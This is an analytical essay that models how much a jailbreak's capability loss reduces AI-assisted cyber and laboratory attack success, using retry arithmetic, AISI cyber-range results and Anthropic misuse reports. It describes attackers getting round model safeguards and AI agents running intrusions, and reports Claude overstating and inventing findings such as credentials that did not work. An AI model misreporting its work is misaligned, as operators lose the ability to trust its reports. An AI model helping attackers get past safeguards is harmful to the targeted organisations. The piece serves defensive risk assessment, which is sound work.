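That doesn't quite prove that the agent repairs its mistakes. Even an agent that made no mistakes would need tokens to get through 32 steps, and a larger budget may let an agent think longer before each action and make fewer errors. To separate these effects, someone would have to read the runs and count how often the agent went back and fixed a mistake.

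The clearest case is the one long task that GPT-5.5 didn't always solve under AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per narrow task, which AISI sets so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the task on every attempt, so its earlier failures came from the token limit rather than a lack of skill. AISI also finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, as one would expect if they are better at recovering from dead ends. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the growth of METR's time horizons.

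A jailbroken agent's chance of finishing a long task depends heavily on how much spare budget it has. Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps, keeps its progress after a failed attempt, and succeeds in half of its attempts. A jailbreak lowers that success rate to 45%, a relative loss of one tenth. If every attempt uses the same amount of the budget, the chance of finishing within the budget is as follows.

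| Budget, in step attempts | Normal | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55% | 25% |
| 80 | 97% | 84% |
| 96 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The normal agent needs 64 attempts on average. If both agents are limited to 64 attempts, the jailbreak eliminates more than half of the successes. If the limit is 96, it eliminates almost none. So depending on the limit, the same small loss per step can look like severe compounding or like no loss, even though no single error in this example is fatal.

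A jailbreak can also use up the token budget directly. If it adds 5,000 tokens, and the harness counts them each time the model reads them, 200 turns would use a million tokens, which is 40% of AISI's smaller budget but only 1% of the larger one. A developer who tested a jailbroken agent under a tight limit could therefore find a large loss that an attacker would avoid by paying for more tokens. The tight limit would still be a sensitive test for whether a loss exists.

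### The hardest network

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't deliberately plant a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

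OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models therefore lost little except time and tokens when they made a wrong move, and repair works best under those conditions.

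The differences in time and cost between runs suggest that the models often had to recover from failed approaches. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model and network were the same, so much of the extra time probably went to approaches that didn't work. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before.

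GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models, took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, making it 2.8 times as slow and 2.6 times as expensive as its successor. The two succeeded equally often. This matches the retry formulas, which predict that lower capability adds work but hardly affects the outcome when an agent keeps its progress and has budget to spare.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the opposite. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gives both models' scores on short tasks and on longer scenarios with several stages. The table also includes AISI's result.

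| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | no runs | all 11 finished runs |

On the first two sets of short tasks, Sol scored 6% and 15% lower than Astra. On the scenarios, it scored less than half as high as Astra, and it never succeeded on Zero Energy. Zhu and colleagues measured losses of 8% to 15% on single questions for the model in their agent experiment. A gap of about that size on short tests can therefore accompany the difference between always and never finishing a long test.

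These results don't show that a jailbreak with a 10% tax would reduce Astra to Sol's level. Astra got perfect scores on the short tests, so they can't measure its full ability, and the real gap between the models is probably wider than 6% or 15%. Sol may also lack a skill that Zero Energy requires, and would then fail however often it tried. A jailbroken Astra would presumably still have that skill but use it less reliably.

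In any case, Astra's results suggest that short tests can miss weaknesses that matter in long tasks. By the product rule, a model with a 100% step success rate should finish every scenario, but Astra finished 59%. If a scenario had 20 equally risky steps, a step success rate of 97.4% would produce that result, and a modest number of short tasks could easily miss a 2.6% error rate. The scenarios may also include difficulties that the short tasks leave out, such as keeping track of what the agent has learned.

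### How far an agent could fall

None of these runs had safeguards to get past, so they don't measure the loss from jailbreaking, but they do show how far such a loss could lower success. If a jailbreak multiplies the hazard by *m*, success on a given task falls from S to S^m. Doubling the hazard is a reasonable case to try, because that is roughly what it would take to lower the score in the biology-agent experiment from 58.6% to 35%, if we treat those scores as success rates.

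The next table shows how doubling and quadrupling the hazard would change the success rates of the two Mythos versions, and a 95% rate used as a cautious stand-in for the Astra models. The last column gives the number of runs, both with and without the jailbreak, needed for an 80% chance of detecting the doubled hazard.

| Normal success | Hazard doubled | Hazard quadrupled | Runs needed for each condition |
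|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 55 |
| 60% | 36% | 13% | 67 |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 470 |

Doubling an agent's hazard removes a share of its successes equal to its normal failure rate. An agent that normally fails 70% of the time loses 70% of its successes, and one that normally fails 5% of the time loses 5%. The same jailbreak could therefore have made the first version of Mythos Preview nearly useless on The Last Ones while barely affecting a model that almost always finishes. Models improve so quickly that any such protection on a fixed task would be temporary. Even with its hazard doubled, the later version of Mythos would finish more often than the first version did with its normal hazard.

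The 95% success rate is an assumption. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level, and doubling the hazard would lower that to 61%. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 940 runs in total, or nearly $160,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Measuring the extra time and tokens that the jailbroken agent needed would probably be cheaper, since the two Astra models differed clearly in cost even though they had the same success rate.

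Spare capability protects an attacker much less if a jailbreak adds new errors than if it multiplies the agent's existing error rate. As calculated earlier, a 2% loss at each of 32 steps roughly halves any agent's success rate, for example from 95% to 50%. On an unmonitored network, though, few of those added errors would end the attack.

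## When attempts are few, costly or watched

An attacker who fails can often try again, so the chance of success on one attempt doesn't measure risk by itself. In the ten-step example, where one wrong step ruins the task, a jailbreak lowers that chance from 35% to 12%. An attacker with only one attempt loses about two thirds of their chance of success. If attempts take very little time or money, the attacker will eventually succeed at either rate, and the lower rate only adds some time and expense.

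### The arithmetic of trying again

If *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − S)ⁿ

To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 6 attempts in normal use and 18 after the jailbreak. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds needs 2.9 attempts on average in normal use and 8.2 after the jailbreak. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network was $168. At that price per attempt, a success would cost an average of about $480 in normal use and $1,380 after the jailbreak.

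Failed attempts can also get an attacker caught. Suppose each one carries a chance *q* of stopping the attacker for good, for example through an arrest. The chance of ever succeeding is then

S ÷ (S + (1 − S)q)

| What limits the attacker | Normal | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35% | 12% |
| Three attempts | 72% | 32% |
| Six attempts | 92% | 54% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending it | 52% | 22% |
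| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending it | 84% | 58% |
| Each failure has a 1% chance of ending it | 98% | 93% |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |

The odds of ever succeeding are the odds of succeeding on a single attempt divided by *q*, the chance that the attacker is stopped after each failure. The jailbreak divides the odds of ever succeeding by 3.9, whatever *q* is. This helps a defender as much as raising *q* from 10% to 39%. When *q* is tiny, the odds are so high that dividing them by 3.9 barely changes the attacker's chance of eventual success.

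Many criminals, however, continue after one success. If successes go unnoticed and an attacker carries on until a failure ends the attempts, the same odds give the average number of victims. With *q* at 10%, that average falls from 5.4 to 1.4, a 74% drop that is the same for any *q*. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a capability loss if the attacker needs only one success, but not if the harm grows with every victim.

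A capability loss helps defenders more when their alarms respond to mistakes than when they respond to all actions equally. If the agent can retry wrong steps, but each wrong step has a 10% chance of ending the attack, the jailbreak lowers success from 90% to 79%. The calculation is the same as for an agent that misses 10% of its errors. If instead every action, right or wrong, has a 1% chance of ending the attack, success falls only from 89% to 88%, because the jailbroken agent takes only about 11% more actions.

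All of this assumes that failures are random rather than persistent.

### Intrusion and laboratory work

Mistakes are easiest to fix when feedback is quick, steps are reversible, retries take few resources and nobody is watching. Computer intrusion usually meets more of these conditions than laboratory work does.

| Condition | Computer intrusion | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Often seconds or minutes | Often a day or more |
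| Reversible steps | A failed login usually leaves the target unchanged | A contaminated cell culture has to be started again |
| Cheap retries | Mostly computing costs | Materials, equipment and days of work |
| No one watching | Depends on the network's defenders and the AI provider | Possibly true in a private laboratory, though suppliers may notice orders |

The last row is the main exception. An intruder may get only a few chances at a guarded network, while someone with a private laboratory and enough supplies could fail for months unnoticed.

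### Intrusion campaigns run by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected by the company in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group had to get around Claude's safeguards first, so these results already reflect any loss of capability from doing so.

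Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The software also saved the state of each operation, so the group could resume it days later. These saved states were in effect checkpoints, and a person reviewed the work at some of them.

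Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report doesn't estimate how much time the checking took or how many intrusions failed because of these errors. A false credential does little harm to an attacker who can test it immediately, but on a well-guarded network the failed login might raise an alarm.

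By 2026, attackers had automated some of this checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, the attacker's workflow retested its agents' findings before adding them to a report. A Russian espionage group had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so the detections served as feedback for the agents. Another group tested attacks on its own copies of security products until one worked. The failed attempts used only computing time, and no defender saw them.

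Some attackers used Claude as an engineering assistant, others had it carry out attacks on targets that a person picked one by one, and some ran groups of agents for hours or days with little supervision. People still generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step, so more automation didn't necessarily mean more harm.

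One French-speaking activist, working alone, got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. If a further capability loss cut the success rate per target as much as in the ten-step example, that number would fall to about five. But if the attempts were independent, the attacker would still have an over 99% chance of breaching at least one organisation and having something to publish.

Another case shows that extra attempts may not help much when the goal is fixed. A criminal found a method that worked against an AI company and repeated it against about thirty such companies in four days. The same person tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. An attacker who needs a particular target can't switch to a weaker one, as an opportunist can, and may keep failing for the same reason.

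Stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, make attempts cheaper still. One campaign used them for a month, while the keys' owners paid for the computing and appeared to be responsible for the activity. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but an attacker with more stolen keys can carry on after a ban.

Google has reported similar cases. In one, according to CyberInsider, a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. ITPro reports that the attacker needed only a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents, and that the operation compromised thousands of credentials.

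In November 2026, Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that it targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The tools were fast but left obvious traces. Otto also reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the October fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

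Errors like these matter little when an attacker can try a huge number of websites. They would matter much more to a spy, because one mistake that defenders notice could end months of access to a guarded network. If a jailbreak made an agent clumsier, the added errors would therefore probably protect a well-monitored ministry better than a neglected website.

These reports cover only attacks that someone noticed, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, so 14 out of 42 isn't a typical success rate. Nobody seems to have compared such a campaign with the same attack by a model without safeguards, so we can't tell from the reports how much capability the attackers lost, only that they kept enough for some serious breaches. In the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the company's more capable Fable and Mythos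 models.

### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial with harmless materials, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these formed the core workflow: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial didn't involve a jailbreak.

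Participants could try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, and the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Both made it easier to correct mistakes than it would be for most novices working alone.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

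The forecasts came from a survey of 77 biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the workflow.

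AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although the difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They succeeded at that task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a model that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

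If a gain of that size multiplied across the three core tasks, the completion rate would nearly triple. The researchers' model instead estimated a 1.3-fold gain for the whole sequence, though the interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35.

Part of the explanation is that AI helped most with a task that many novices could already do. In the AI group, 53 people grew cells successfully and 4 of them completed the workflow, compared with 42 and 5 in the internet group. If AI had improved only cell growing, by the amount observed, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to 8.2%. A trial would need about 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

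The models were less helpful with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or materials. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. A novice may not notice such a mistake until an experiment fails much later.

Hong and colleagues note that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also used models from mid-2025, and the participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

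In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers contrasts this result with benchmark scores. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers in the laboratory. For the same reason, it is hard to predict a jailbreak's effect from exam scores. A jailbreak can weaken the AI's help, but it doesn't affect the person's own skill. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely and a jailbreak cancels a quarter of that benefit, the chance of success falls by only 7%. It could fall further if the jailbroken model's wrong answers misled people who would have done better without it.

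### Counting fatal errors in plans

Developers also test how well AI can plan a whole project on paper. For its April 2026 safety report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virology procedure within 16 hours. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail, so the test is close to a series system with 18 steps.

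The last column below shows the share of plans that would have no fatal errors under the product rule, assuming all 18 errors are equally likely and independent.

| Who wrote the plan | Average fatal errors | Predicted chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 4.0 | 1.1% |
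| Anthropic's threshold for a notable result | 1.8 | 15% |

Every plan had fatal errors, and the best plans had two. Yet Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two automated tests of long virology tasks. A plan can score highly for its correct parts and still be certain to fail because of its fatal errors.

The version of Mythos Preview in this trial didn't refuse requests, so its users didn't need a jailbreak that might have made it less capable. If a jailbreak made each of the 18 points 10% less likely to be right, the average number of fatal errors per plan would rise from 4.3 to 5.7, about the level of the Opus 4.5 group. The predicted chance of a flawless plan would fall from 0.7% to 0.1%. When success is this rare, the loss still matters even if the attacker writes many plans. With twenty independent plans, the chance that at least one was flawless would fall from 14% to 2%,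 and the attacker would still have to recognise it.

The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, so small differences between them could be luck. The errors also may not be independent. All five plans that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent had between three and five fatal errors. If errors were independent and equally likely, five plans would be that similar only about 8% of the time. The model may have kept making some of the same mistakes, and more attempts wouldn't fix those.

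Anthropic reported a similar result for Mythos 5 in June 2026. Five teams of non-experts thought the model had helped with most stages of planning, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model underestimated how failures in laboratory work compound. An attacker who trusted its estimates would probably plan for far too few attempts.

A flawless plan wouldn't guarantee success, because someone would still have to carry it out. Anthropic notes that the procedure is difficult even for experts.

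### How risk models multiply the stages

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 paper, combines such probabilities to estimate expected yearly losses from AI-assisted cyber-attacks. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each attack consists of tactics, such as getting into a computer network, and each tactic consists of techniques. If a tactic requires several techniques, the model multiplies their chances of success. The model also uses the AI's benchmark scores as inputs.

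The paper's estimate for today's best AI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to it, so it leaves out any jailbreak tax. A modeller could include the tax by lowering the chance of success for each technique that relies on AI. The effect would depend on how many of the techniques have to work. Suppose a tactic has three techniques, each with a 50% chance of success, and a jailbreak lowers these to 45%. If all three have to work, the chance of completing the tactic falls by 27%, from 12.5% to 9.1%. If any one is enough, it falls by 5%, from 87.5% to 83.4%.

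The paper acknowledges that its network can't show how success in one tactic changes the chance of success in another. If a jailbroken agent that copes with the early tactics is likely to cope with the later ones too, multiplying an average loss across all the tactics would exaggerate the protection, as it does with clustered failures.

A modeller would also have to decide whether attackers respond to the loss. In a simple model,

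expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × S × harm per success

In the ten-step example, the jailbreak lowers S by 65%. If the number of attempts stays the same, expected harm falls by the same amount. If attackers make 2.9 times as many attempts, it returns to its original level. Attackers with cheap computing and plenty of targets might make the extra attempts, while others might decide that some attacks are no longer worth the cost. Anthropic argues that cheap automation has made previously marginal targets worth attacking, and a capability loss would partly reverse that.

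### Can a person supply the missing steps?

Few attackers have to rely on AI alone. A person could take over the steps a jailbroken model gets wrong, and the extra errors might then hardly matter. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign already did some of this work when they checked Claude's claims. Attackers may not need exceptional technical skill. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers stood out for how they organised the AI's work.

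The operator still has to recognise the errors. Suppose an expert notices and fixes 90% of the model's mistakes, and a novice fixes 10%. In the ten-step example, the jailbreak lowers the expert's chance of finishing from 90% to 83%, and the novice's from 39% to 15%. A capability loss would therefore protect much better against novices than against experts, and novices are also the most dependent on AI.

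The biology results mostly fit this pattern. Reviewers of Mythos Preview agreed that it helped most where users knew least, but one warned that people may just be worse at seeing errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. The model occasionally made mistakes that would have been disastrous if uncaught, and it recovered poorly when people pointed out its errors. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question.

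An exercise on protecting a crop from disease gave a different result. Six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three generalists' teams produced better plans than any of the specialists' teams. People with scientific training and help using a model may therefore not need specialist knowledge to get good work from it. But the graders judged only written plans, so the exercise didn't test whether the teams could make them work in a laboratory.

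Human repair also takes time, which limits the number of attacks one person can run. If the operator fixes every wrong step, a ten-step attack needs one correction on average in normal use and 1.9 after the jailbreak. The attack succeeds in both cases, but an operator who spends most of the day on corrections can run only about half as many attacks after the jailbreak. Someone with a single target could probably accept that. It would be a bigger problem for the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report who used AI to attack dozens of victims at once.
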